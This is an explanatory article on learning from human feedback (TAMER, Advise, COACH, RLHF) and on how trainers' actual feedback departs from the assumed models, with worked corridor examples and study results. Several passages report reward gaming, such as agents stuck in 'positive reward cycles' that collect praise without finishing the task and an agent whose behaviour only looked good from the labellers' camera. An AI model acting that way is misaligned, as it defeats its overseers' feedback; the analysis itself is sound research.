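# Learning from human feedback when trainers do not behave as the algorithm assumes

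## What does a learning algorithm assume about its trainer?

Interactive learning from human feedback is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, a person responds, and the program changes its behaviour based on the response. Engineers use it when nobody can write the goal as a formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot whose owner can probably tell good help from bad, but is unlikely to be able to specify a numerical score for every situation. The person who responds is called the trainer, though in many experiments the trainer is simulated. A trainer need not be able to do the task. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the trainer to a sports coach, who can improve an athlete without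 being able to perform as well.

A response such as "good" or "I prefer the first one" is evidence about what the trainer wants. To use it, an algorithm needs a feedback model, which is a rule that connects the trainer's goal to the trainer's responses. In one common feedback model, trainers label good actions correctly nine times in ten, and in another, their choices between two answers follow a particular curve. Misspecification is any mismatch between the assumed rule and the process that produces the feedback. Some mismatch is nearly certain with real people, so the useful questions are how large it is, what kind it is and how much it harms learning.

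### The loop, in a small example

Every method here runs the same loop. The learner takes an action or proposes an output, the trainer responds, and the learner updates.

Suppose a delivery robot stands at a junction in an office and has to reach its charging dock. It can take a short corridor and arrive on its second move, or a long one and arrive on its fourth. The state is where the robot stands, and the action is the move it makes there. Each move earns a numerical reward, which is 10 if the move ends at the dock and 0 otherwise. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives k moves after the first move by γ<sup>k</sup>. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions, consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the rules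 for moving between states.

The action value Q<sup>π</sup>(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards if the robot takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. With γ = 0.9, the short corridor has Q = 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the long one Q = 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The state value V<sup>π</sup>(s) is the average of these, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. For a robot that tosses a coin at the junction it is 8.145. The advantage is the difference:

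$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

So the coin-tossing robot has an advantage of +0.855 for the short corridor and −0.855 for the long one. These advantages change with the policy, even if the building stays the same. Once the robot takes the short corridor almost every time, V is close to 9, the advantage of the short corridor is close to 0, and that of the long one is close to −1.71.

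Regret is the value lost by not making the best choice. Each detour loses 9 − 7.29 = 1.71, so a robot that makes 20 detours in 100 trips has a regret of 34.2, or 0.342 per trip on average. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot would observe its reward of 10 from the environment, but a robot that learns from feedback alone observes only the trainer's reactions.

### Four kinds of feedback and the model behind each

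The simplest trainer has two buttons, "right" and "wrong". The Advise algorithm of Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), rests on the assumption that this trainer knows the right answer and that noise creeps in on the way to the learner, so that each label is correct with a fixed probability p, the consistency. Let Δ be the number of "right" labels on an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the action was as likely as not to be optimal before any labels came in, then afterwards

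$$P(\text{optimal}) = \frac{p^{\Delta}}{p^{\Delta} + (1-p)^{\Delta}}$$

Each "right" multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p), and each "wrong" divides them by the same amount. At p = 0.9, a surplus of two "right" labels raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.988. At p = 0.5 it stays at 0.5, because the labels carry no information. Below 0.5 the labels are informative again, but each "right" lowers the probability. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) points out that a trainer who is always wrong is therefore as helpful as one who is always right, provided the algorithm has the correct p. In its experiments with simulated trainers on a small Pac-Man grid, fixing p at an incorrect value did severe damage. The formula shows why. If the true consistency is 0.6 but the algorithm uses 0.9, two surplus "right" labels raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.988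 when they justify only 0.69.

Numeric praise is harder to interpret, since a "+1" could stand for several of the quantities above. Zhang and colleagues separate methods that treat it as a reward, an instant rating of one move, from methods that treat it as something closer to value. Among the latter, the TAMER algorithm treats praise as roughly the action value under the policy that the trainer has in mind, and the COACH algorithm treats it as the advantage over the learner's current policy. For the robot at the junction, a TAMER-style trainer always gives 9 for the short corridor and 7.29 for the long one. A COACH-style trainer gives +0.855 for the short corridor at first, then less as the robot learns to choose it, and eventually nothing. An algorithm built for the first trainer would treat the second trainer's silence as a sign that the short corridor had become worse.

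In the third family the trainer repairs the output. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, describe a search engine that presents the ranking A, B, C, D and sees the user click on B and D. From the clicks it infers that the user would have preferred the ranking B, D, A, C. Nobody supposes this to be the best possible ranking, only a better one than the original. They make "better" precise with a fraction α between 0 and 1 and a slack ξ. Write U for the user's true utility, y for the proposal, ȳ for the correction and y* for the best available output. Then

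$$U(\bar{y}) - U(y) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\bigl(U(y^*) - U(y)\bigr) - \xi$$

Suppose the proposal is worth 4 to the user and the best output is worth 10. With α = 0.5, a satisfactory correction gains at least half of the missing 6, so it is worth at least 7. A correction worth only 5 has a slack of 2, and one worth 3, which is worse than the proposal, has a slack of 4. Any feedback satisfies the inequality if the slack ξ is large enough, so by itself the inequality only measures how far the user's feedback fell short.

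The last family, and by now the most widely used, is the choice between options. The usual model is the Boltzmann-rational one, in which a person picks option c from a set of options with probability proportional to exp(β·r(c)). Here r(c) is the option's value to the person and β is a rationality constant: at β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option wins nearly always. For two options this becomes the Bradley–Terry model,

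$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))\bigr)}$$

which usually appears with β set to 1. A trainer who compares the two corridors, worth 9 and 7.29, then prefers the short one 85% of the time. With β = 3 it would be 99%. One way to arrive at the formula, as Kaufmann and colleagues explain, is to suppose that people perceive each value with a random error added and pick whatever looks largest. If the errors have a particular bell-like shape (the Gumbel distribution), the Boltzmann formula follows exactly. Another shape would give another curve, and convenience has a good deal to do with the choice, since this one has a closed form that is easy to differentiate. A common patch has the labeller follow the curve in 90% of cases and answer at random in the rest, which would bring the 85% down to 81%.

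Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, went further and modelled many kinds of feedback as choices of this form. They treat a correction as a choice among all the nudges the person could have given, and praise as a choice of what the robot did over what the person had expected it to do. Using a single form is simpler, but it adds another assumption that could be wrong, because nobody observes the set of nudges a person had in mind. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that guessing this set wrongly can worsen the estimate of the reward.

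In a dueling bandit problem, the algorithm repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one the trainer prefers. Shivaswamy and Joachims contrast this with corrections, where the algorithm supplies one option and the trainer supplies the other.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model, often a neural network, to human comparisons and then trains a policy to score well on it. Kaufmann and colleagues trace its modern form to two groups that independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011, and they attribute its fame to large language models.

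Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry curve but replaces an answer's score with a measure of how much more probable the policy makes that answer than a fixed reference policy does.

### From a feedback model to an estimate

A feedback model gives the probability of each possible response under each hypothesis about what the trainer wants. If the responses are independent, the likelihood of a hypothesis is the product of the probabilities of the trainer's actual responses under that hypothesis. An algorithm can combine the likelihood with prior probabilities by Bayes' rule, as Jeon and colleagues do, or pick the hypothesis with the highest likelihood, as RLHF usually does when it fits its reward model.

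When the feedback model is right, and the responses can tell the hypotheses apart, maximum likelihood finds the truth given enough data. When the model is wrong, the estimate still converges, but to something else. To say what, one needs the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the real distribution of responses g to an assumed distribution f:

$$D_{KL}(g \,\|\, f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim g}\left[\log \frac{g(x)}{f(x)}\right]$$

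The KL divergence from the true distribution g to the model's distribution f(·|θ) is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Stanford lecture notes, *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), give the argument linking it to maximum likelihood. As data accumulate, the average log-likelihood of a hypothesis θ approaches the expectation of log f(x|θ) under g. That expectation equals the expectation of log g(x), which does not depend on θ, minus the KL divergence. Maximising the likelihood therefore amounts to minimising the divergence, and the estimate approaches the member of the assumed family closest to the real process, called the pseudo-true value. A rigorous proof needs a unique minimum and some regularity conditions, and *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits the proofs to Huber in 1967 and White in 1982.

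The closest member of the family in this sense may or may not be good enough. For one corridor, the label model with p fixed at 0.9 has only two members: either the corridor is the right one and 90% of its labels are "right", or it is the wrong one and 10% are. A real trainer who answers "right" 60% of the time fits neither. The divergence from the first member is 0.31 and from the second 0.75, so after enough labels the estimate settles on "right". If the corridor is the short one and the trainer is merely careless, this conclusion is correct and the wrong p does no lasting harm. But if the corridor is the long one and the trainer likes it because it is easier to watch, the estimate still settles on "right", with a confidence that grows as labels accumulate.

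A second problem is that the divergence compares distributions of feedback and does not directly measure errors in the rewards. Suppose a decisive trainer picks the short corridor in 99% of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 can match that frequency exactly, with zero divergence, by setting the reward gap between the corridors to log 99, or about 4.6, when the true gap is 1.71. The model ranks the corridors correctly, but a robot that had to choose between the detour and scratching a wall would give too much weight to avoiding the detour and scratch too many walls. Comparisons alone cannot determine the gap, because a larger β and a larger gap produce identical choices. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that estimating β requires calibration on a known reward, which most tasks do not offer.

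The convergence result also requires independent responses from one fixed distribution, which is hard to meet in interactive learning. The learner influences which responses it gets by choosing what to show the trainer, and the trainer may react to the learner's progress, which would change g.

### How trainers deviate

| Deviation | What it could look like at the junction | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
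| Random noise | The trainer hits the wrong button one time in ten, whichever corridor it is | Consistency p for labels, flip rate ε for comparisons |
| Systematic bias | The trainer favours the long corridor because the camera covers it better | KL divergence between real and assumed feedback |
| Dependence on the learner's behaviour | Praise for the short corridor dries up once the robot takes it every time | No standard number; the remedy is a model in which feedback depends on the current policy |
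| Budgeted corruption | An intruder alters the feedback, up to a fixed total | Corruption budget C |
| Fully arbitrary feedback | Any response at all, in any order | None |

The slack ξ can fall under more than one row because it measures how far each correction fell short, whatever the reason. Its sum over all rounds plays much the same role for corrections as C does for other feedback.

Random noise averages out, unlike bias, but the two are hard to tell apart from outside. Kaufmann and colleagues collect agreement rates from work on language models. In one project on summaries, researchers agreed with the hired labellers 77% of the time and with each other only 73% of the time. In another, on following instructions, labellers agreed with each other in about 73% of cases. Some of the disagreement is difference of taste rather than error, and a bias that all labellers share produces no disagreement,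 so these figures do not show how often labellers choose the wrong answer. As examples of shared bias, the survey reports that people who judge language models' answers tend to favour assertiveness over factual accuracy, which is harder to check, and that in one control task the agent learned a behaviour that looked good only from the labellers' camera angle.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports the more hopeful finding that a Boltzmann model with a fitted β approximates many known systematic biases tolerably well. A better β moves the assumed family closer to the real trainer, but usually does not put the real trainer inside the family.

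Dependence on the learner's behaviour gets its own row because even a sensible trainer can show it. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that people gave different feedback for the same action depending on how well the learner had done before. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, would also have a feedback model depend on the trainer's condition, such as exhaustion, and the state of the interface.

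Noise and corruption can produce the same number of wrong answers but have very different effects. At a flip rate of 5%, a thousand comparisons contain about fifty reversed ones, scattered over every junction in the building. An adversary who may reverse fifty comparisons can choose them all from one junction and change the result there. A guarantee that holds against the adversary also covers random flips, as long as there are no more than fifty, but it has to be weaker or require more data than one designed for noise alone.

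### Regret against what?

Suppose the trainer mixes up the two corridors and sends 9 for every long trip and 7.29 for every short one. After 100 trips by the long corridor, the robot has received the highest possible total feedback, so its regret is zero measured against the feedback but 171 measured against the trainer's true goal. For a robot that took the short corridor every time, these two figures would be reversed.

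Both quantities are called regret in the literature, but a theorem about one does not necessarily apply to the other. Shivaswamy and Joachims bound regret against the true goal by summing differences in the user's true utility U, which the algorithm never observes. MacGlashan and colleagues likewise take the goal to be the policy that the trainer is trying to teach, and warn against treating feedback as a reward to maximise. Earlier work had shown that doing so often produces "positive reward cycles", in which an agent keeps collecting praise without doing the task. When the feedback is arbitrary and the learner has no other information, a theorem can bound only regret against the feedback, because no assumption links the feedback to the goal.

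A limit on the corruption joins the two. Suppose that in each round the numeric feedback for any action differs from its true value by at most some amount, and that these amounts add up to no more than C. Moving from true values to feedback then changes the total of the best policy by at most C, and the learner's own total by at most C as well, so

$$\text{regret against the true goal} \;\le\; \text{regret against the feedback} + 2C$$

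In the mixed-up office, C is 1.71 × 100 = 171, and the bound allows a true regret of 342, twice the actual regret. If C has no limit, the right-hand side is infinite and the inequality holds for any true regret. The true regret on the left-hand side can also be undefined, because Metz and colleagues note that a true reward may not exist, especially where people judge by taste and their preferences are inconsistent. For such a trainer, only regret against the feedback has a definite meaning.

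## What happens when praise and criticism do not mean what the algorithm assumes?

When a trainer presses a button marked "good", the press could mean that the robot's last move was worth a lot, that it was the correct move, or that it was better than the robot's usual behaviour. The learning algorithms TAMER, Advise and COACH are built on these three meanings, respectively. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists TAMER and COACH as forerunners of the methods now used on large language models. Real trainers do not stick to one meaning, and how much harm this does depends on the algorithm.

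### How each algorithm uses a piece of praise

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, fits a model that predicts the trainer's feedback for each action in each state. The trainer sends a number after the robot moves, but people react roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late. If the robot decides many times a second, TAMER divides the number among the recent moves. It shifts its predictions for those moves towards the number, then chooses the next action with the highest predicted feedback.

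TAMER does not add up feedback over future moves. This causes no trouble for the delivery robot at the office junction as long as the trainer sends 9 for the short corridor and 7.29 for the long one, because those numbers already include the rest of the trip. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) gives pseudocode for the original TAMER in which a feedback of zero triggers no update, so the trainer's silence has no effect.

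Advise turns Δ<sub>a</sub>, the surplus of "right" over "wrong" labels on action a, into a probability that the action is optimal, using an assumed consistency p. In their experiments Griffith and colleagues also assume that only one action per state is optimal, which gives

$$\pi_F(s,a) \;\propto\; p^{\Delta_{a}}\,(1-p)^{\sum_{j \neq a}\Delta_{j}}$$

so that a "right" for the long corridor also counts against the short one. Advise then multiplies these probabilities by the ones the robot has worked out from its own experience of the environment's reward, and rescales them to sum to 1.

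The assumed p therefore determines how easily the trainer can overrule the robot. Suppose the robot's early experience gives the short corridor a probability of only 0.3, and the trainer has given that corridor two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones. If the algorithm assumes p = 0.9, the labels alone give a probability of 0.988, and combining them with the robot's experience lowers it only to 0.97. If it assumes p = 0.6, the probability falls from 0.692 to 0.49, which leaves the robot undecided.

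COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) changes the policy directly. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, α for a step size and f for the trainer's feedback on action a in state s. The update is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(s,a)}{\pi_\theta(s,a)}$$

The gradient ∇π points in the direction that makes the action more probable, so praise raises the action's probability, criticism lowers it, and silence leaves the policy unchanged. Suppose the coin-tossing robot has one adjustable preference for each corridor, and α is 1. The robot tries the short corridor, and the trainer sends that move's advantage, +0.855. The probability of the short corridor rises from 0.5 to 0.70. The robot's average value at the junction is now 8.49, so the trainer sends only +0.51 the next time the robot makes the same move.

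MacGlashan and colleagues derive their convergence proof from the policy gradient theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning. If the expected feedback equals the action value Q<sup>π</sup>(s, a) minus any amount that depends only on the state, these updates converge to a local optimum of the expected discounted reward. The subtracted amount does not change the average update because the probabilities of all actions sum to 1. A bonus given equally for every action makes each action more likely when it is taken, but these increases cancel on average. The advantage is the special case in which the subtracted amount is V<sup>π</sup>(s).

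They also argue that the advantage reproduces three habits of skilled animal trainers. These trainers praise big improvements more than small ones, gradually reduce praise once a behaviour is established, and reward a mediocre action while the animal is doing something worse but punish the same action once the animal can do better. To give the exact advantage, a trainer would need direct access to the learner's policy, but in practice people estimate it by watching the learner.

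### The virtual dog

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people's feedback depends on the learner's past behaviour. They hired participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green, an "alright" dog avoided the green but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest route that avoided the green. Participants saw examples of all three and were told which kind their dog was. After every step they set a slider between −50 and 50, with scolding and a mild electric shock on the negative side, praise and treats on the positive side, and "do nothing" at zero.

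The slider had no effect on the dog. The dog's behavior was bad, alright or good in the first two episodes, depending on the group, and alright in the third for every group. The researchers compared the groups' feedback on the first step of the third episode, which was the same step in every group.

| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean feedback | Median | What the advantage would predict |
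|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | Positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | About zero |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | Negative, and the lowest of the three |

If feedback depended only on the action, all three groups would have given about the same feedback. Instead, the group with the formerly bad dog gave positive feedback, while the other two gave negative feedback (p < 0.01 for both comparisons). This is good evidence against any algorithm that assumes a fixed rating for each action. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) accordingly describes feedback that depends on the current policy as the more accurate model.

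The same numbers fit COACH's own model poorly, though. A dog that is alright for the third time in a row is behaving as usual, so its action value equals its state value and the advantage is zero. The measured mean was −18.3, significantly different from zero (p < 0.01). Under this model, the formerly good dog, which had got worse, should have received the harshest feedback, but on average people were milder with it than with the dog that had not changed (this difference was not significant).

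The instructions may explain part of this. Participants had to teach the fastest route, so a detour was wrong no matter how often the dog had taken it before. Trainers might therefore have penalized the dog for falling short of the fastest route but given it credit for improving. Or they may have been irritated with the unchanged dog because it had ignored two episodes of feedback. The design cannot separate these explanations.

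For COACH, the mismatch may be less serious than it looks. A trainer who measures each step against the best route subtracts the same amount from the feedback for every action in a given state, and such amounts cancel on average. The proof requires that feedback differ between actions in the right proportion. The dog study does not test this, because it varied the dog's history and kept the action fixed.

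### What else people do with a reward button

An earlier experiment found several other habits among trainers that none of the three algorithms allows for. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake in a kitchen with about 10,000 states. Sophie ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the discounted sum of future rewards for each action. Participants used the mouse to send any reward between −1 and 1, and they could attach it to a particular object. In the instructions, the researchers called these rewards feedback messages and said that participants could not tell Sophie what to do. All but one of the 18 taught Sophie the task.

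Many participants still tried to tell Sophie what to do. Fifteen of the 18 gave rewards to the bowl or baking tray while it sat empty on the shelf in front of her. An empty bowl or tray on the shelf is not progress on the task, so a positive reward for it makes sense only as a hint to pick it up. For eight participants, fewer than half of the rewards attached to objects were for the object Sophie had last used.

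Rewards were also mostly positive, 69.8% on average. Most participants already leaned towards praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly, so her improvement does not fully explain this. Some said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people stopped punishing because a Q-learning agent shows no immediate reaction to punishment, so it seems to be ignoring them.

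Sophie's trainers gave more rewards per action as training went on, and by the third quarter many were giving about one per action or more. The researchers had expected the opposite, and older work had reported that trainers taper off. MacGlashan and colleagues cite such tapering as a sign of policy-dependent feedback, though they grant that fatigue would also explain it. Sophie's trainers reported that they had realised at some point that their rewards were working. So whether trainers give less praise over time probably depends on what they believe about the learner, as well as on how well it is doing.

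A hint about the next move causes similar errors in all three algorithms. Suppose the delivery robot has just rolled backwards, and the trainer presses "good" to encourage it towards the short corridor. TAMER raises its prediction for rolling backwards, Advise records a "right" label for it, and COACH makes it more probable. Corrections for slow human reactions make the error worse, because they assign the praise to an even earlier move.

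Trainers' tendency to praise affects TAMER and COACH differently. Suppose a trainer adds the same bonus to every rating. TAMER then predicts higher ratings for the moves the robot has tried. If its predictions start at zero, a mediocre move with a bonus can outrank a better one that the robot has never made. For COACH, the bonus cancels on average if the robot picks its actions at random according to its policy.

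*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested Deep COACH, a version of COACH for neural networks, in the video game Minecraft. Deep COACH always takes the most probable action, because a trainer cannot follow an agent that keeps switching at random, although the researchers acknowledge that the theory behind their update calls for random choice. Only the most probable action therefore receives a generous trainer's extra praise, which can fix the agent in whatever it happens to be doing. The trainers in Minecraft still taught their tasks from raw pixels in 10 to 15 minutes, using only −1, 0 and 1 as feedback, so this weakness does not necessarily prevent learning when a trainer is willing to criticise.

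For Advise, no single value of p is correct when a trainer leans towards praise. Suppose a trainer marks 95% of correct moves "right" but also 60% of incorrect ones, so that labels on incorrect moves are correct only 40% of the time. If the robot has tried only the long corridor, which is the incorrect move, twenty labels will contain about four more "right" than "wrong". With p set to 0.9, the robot then assigns a probability of more than 99.9% to the long corridor being correct. Twenty labels on the short corridor would reverse this, because they would contain about eighteen more "right" than "wrong", but the robot gets those labels only if it tries that corridor.

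### When the trainer is less reliable than Advise assumes

Let p be the true consistency and p̂ the value that Advise uses. Each label on the correct action changes the log-odds that it is optimal by an average of

$$(2p - 1)\,\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

As long as p̂ is above 0.5, the sign of the expected update depends only on the true p, so a wrong p̂ does no lasting harm when the trainer is merely careless. With a true p of 0.4, however, more labels make the learner increasingly certain that the correct action is wrong. After 100 labels, the expected surplus of correct over incorrect labels is −20. The odds against the correct corridor are then 9<sup>20</sup> to 1 at p̂ = 0.9, and about 3,300 to 1 even at a cautious p̂ of 0.6.

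An overestimated p̂ does harm early in training. If a trainer with p = 0.6 gives the correct action ten labels, "wrong" outnumbers "right" about one time in six. Even if "wrong" leads by only two, the smallest possible margin, a learner with p̂ = 0.9 gives the correct action a probability of 0.012, while one with p̂ = 0.6 gives it 0.31. A learner that follows the labels closely may then stop trying that action and never collect the labels that would fix the error.

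Griffith and colleagues measured the effect of noise in two small games with a simulated trainer. Pac-Man was played on a 5 × 5 grid with two food pellets and one ghost, and Frogger on a 4 × 4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. They compared Advise with three methods that first turn "right" and "wrong" into positive and negative numbers. Action Biasing adds the numbers to the learner's own estimates when it chooses an action. Control Sharing sometimes chooses the action using the human feedback instead of those estimates. Reward Shaping adds the numbers to the environment's reward. The table shows averages over 500 runs of 300 episodes. Zero means no better than learning without a trainer, and higher is better. The heading of the published table appears to swap the settings of the two middle conditions, so the rows here follow the paper's text.

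| Simulated trainer | Pac-Man: Advise | Pac-Man: other three | Frogger: Advise | Frogger: other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every move, always correct | 0.77 | 0.34 to 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.07 to 0.16 |
| Labels every move, 55% correct | −0.01 | −2.87 to −0.33 | 0.02 | −0.32 to 0.05 |
| Labels 10% of moves, always correct | 0.21 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| Labels 50% of moves, 80% correct | 0.13 | −0.18 to 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.01 to 0.09 |

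When 55% of the labels were correct, Advise gained almost nothing from them but lost nothing either, while in Pac-Man the other methods did much worse than a learner with no trainer. The comparison somewhat favours Advise, because it received the true p in every condition while the other methods kept settings that the researchers had tuned for a perfect trainer. When they varied the size of the numbers in Action Biasing, the best size for the 55% trainer in Pac-Man was zero, which amounts to ignoring the trainer. The row therefore mostly shows the value of knowing how accurate the trainer is. In a larger Frogger with 33,360 labelled states, Advise still helped with its one setting unchanged, and the others had almost no effect until retuned.

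They also deliberately gave Advise wrong values of p. The true value was 0.8, with labels on half the moves. Assuming 0.55 wasted most of the feedback, as the formula implies, but assuming 1.0 made learning faster than assuming 0.8. If a state collects dozens of labels that are 80% correct, the majority is almost always right, and the learner loses little by trusting it at once. Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimates can produce a bad policy when feedback is rare, and they leave estimating p during learning to future work.

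In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), Cruz, Magg and colleagues found much less tolerance for error. Their trainer was a program that advised a simulated robot on its next action as the robot wiped a table. When the program gave advice on a quarter of the moves, it was about as useful as no trainer if its advice was right 80% of the time, and nearly as good as a perfect trainer if its advice was right 95% of the time. When only 75% of the advice was right, giving more of it slightly reduced the robot's reward.

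Two differences from Advise probably explain the contrast. The robot carried out each piece of advice as it came, without pooling it with earlier advice, so errors could not average out. Also, a single wrong move, such as grabbing the cup while holding the sponge, could end the episode with a penalty. With a poor trainer, a robot that ignored three quarters of its advice did better than an obedient one, but with a good trainer it did worse.

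The same experiments give a reason to doubt that one number can describe a trainer. The program that had earned the most reward on its own was a worse trainer than one with a mediocre record, because it had practised a single short route and never visited some other states. Its advice would be reliable on that route and close to guesswork elsewhere, so a single p would understate its reliability on the route and overstate it elsewhere.

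### Praise that fades

COACH still works when a trainer stops praising a behaviour the agent has already learned, because it leaves the policy unchanged when there is no feedback. TAMER also ignores complete silence, but weak praise can undo what it learned from strong praise.

MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever a ball was in view and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They taught it to stay with many rapid rewards, which added up to a large signal, and then taught it to drive toward the cylinder. When both objects were in view, it correctly stayed, but after the trainer rewarded it once for staying, it drove forward. TAMER had treated the single reward as a new, much lower measurement of what staying was worth, so its prediction for staying fell below its prediction for driving.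 In COACH, by contrast, any positive reward makes the behaviour more probable.

The longer comparison on the same robot also favoured COACH, which learned all five behaviours in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple ones and failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts. But the only trainer was a co-author of the paper, who deliberately used the fading and graded praise that COACH expects. The comparison therefore tested COACH only with a cooperative expert, so it does not show how COACH would do with the participants from the dog study.

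Their simulations are more systematic. An agent had to cross an 8 × 5 grid to a goal without stepping on a row of penalised cells, and the researchers ran each combination of algorithm and simulated trainer 99 times. One trainer sent only the task's own rewards, one praised every move that agreed with an optimal policy, and one sent the exact advantage. When the trainer praised correct moves, TAMER and COACH both did well, with TAMER slightly better. When the trainer sent the advantage, COACH did best. TAMER's median run caught up after about ten episodes, but 29% of its runs never reached the goal in 100 episodes.

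The update rule printed for TAMER in these simulations adds a fraction of each feedback value to the prediction, whereas the usual TAMER moves the prediction towards the feedback. Weak praise could not lower a prediction under the printed rule, so these failures must have a different cause from the TurtleBot's. The 29% figure may not hold for other versions of TAMER.

COACH did poorly when trained only on the task's own rewards, because almost all of them come at the end and basic COACH applies feedback only to the latest move. An eligibility trace addresses this by keeping a running record of recent moves, so that one piece of feedback adjusts all of them. Each move's weight is multiplied by a factor λ at each step, so older moves are adjusted less. With λ = 0.9, COACH learned reasonable behaviour, although a longer memory also has a drawback.

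### Positive reward cycles

Q-learning failed in the same simulations when the trainer praised every correct move, because it found a positive reward cycle and kept collecting praise without finishing the task. Griffith and colleagues also ran into cycles. In Frogger, Reward Shaping could send the agent into infinite loops unless they kept the bonuses very small, and their Pac-Man moved back and forth between two neighbouring cells until the ghost came near. Potential-based shaping would prevent such cycles by restricting bonuses to a form that cannot change the best policy, but Griffith and colleagues note that infrequent or inconsistent human feedback violates its conditions.

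According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main theoretical contribution of this line of work is the recognition that human feedback is not a reward in the ordinary sense. Basic COACH and TAMER avoid cycles because they never add praise for later moves to the value of an earlier one. Shah and colleagues wanted their algorithm to also work for trainers who give ordinary rewards, and this reintroduced the risk of cycles.

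Shah and colleagues' algorithm, E-COACH (episodic COACH), keeps a trace that does not fade, so each piece of feedback adjusts every decision made so far in the episode. Unlike the original COACH, it multiplies the feedback at step t by γ<sup>t</sup>, where γ is the discount factor. They illustrate the need for this discount with five states in a row, where the agent starts in the middle. The optimal values they give are consistent with rewards of 4 and then 10 on the left, and 10 and then 0 on the right. Going left is then worth 4 + 10γ and going right is worth 10, so going left is better only when γ is above 0.6. At γ = 0.5, going right is better, 10 against 9, but an algorithm that ignores the discount goes left because it values that path at 14. A fading trace with decay factor λ = γ would also give the right answer in this example, but Shah and colleagues object that λ discounts later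 rewards without correcting the weight given to states that the agent reaches late.

They prove convergence for three kinds of trainer:

- *Reward feedback.* The trainer sends the task's reward for each move. Summed over an episode, the updates credit each decision with the discounted total of the rewards that followed it. This matches REINFORCE, a classic policy gradient algorithm, in expectation, so E-COACH converges to a local optimum or a saddle point. The paper notes that people seldom give feedback of this sort.
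- *Advantage feedback.* The advantages of later moves average out to zero under the current policy, so each decision ends up credited with its own advantage.
- *Policy feedback.* The trainer sends 1 for a move that agrees with the target policy and 0 otherwise. E-COACH treats these numbers as rewards. The target policy earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, every deviation removes a term, and so the policy that collects the most feedback is the target policy.

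The argument for policy feedback relies on a more general theorem. If every policy that is optimal for the feedback is also optimal for the task, then a policy within δ of one of these optimal policies loses at most Wδ on the task, where W is the largest absolute value that any policy can have from the start. This links regret under the feedback to regret on the task, however much the feedback and the task's rewards differ numerically. The argument assumes that E-COACH gets within δ of an optimal policy, but the proof for reward feedback guarantees only a local optimum or a saddle point.

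The larger problem is the infinite sum. It requires the trainer to go on sending 1 for ever, and many tasks end when the agent reaches the goal. The following arithmetic is not in the paper. Put the delivery robot one move away from its dock, and let the episode end when it docks. Driving in earns 1 and nothing more. Backing away earns 0, returning earns 1, and repeating this for ever earns

$$0 + \gamma + 0 + \gamma^3 + 0 + \gamma^5 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

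The cycle is worth more than 1 when γ² + γ > 1, or when γ is above about 0.618. At γ = 0.9 it is worth 4.74. The policy that collects the most feedback is then no longer the target policy, so the theorem's condition fails, and a better optimiser only finds the cycle more reliably. The same calculation explains why Q-learning failed in the simulations by MacGlashan and colleagues, where γ was 0.99. Reaching the goal earned 5, while a cycle of this kind was worth almost 50.

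A trainer can prevent the cycle by continuing to praise the robot after it docks, which restores the infinite sum, or by criticising it for backing away. If backing away earns −c instead of 0, the cycle earns more than docking only when c is less than γ² + γ − 1. At γ = 0.9, criticism at least 0.71 times as strong as praise is enough. Trainers like Sophie's, who prefer to encourage, might not criticise that strongly.

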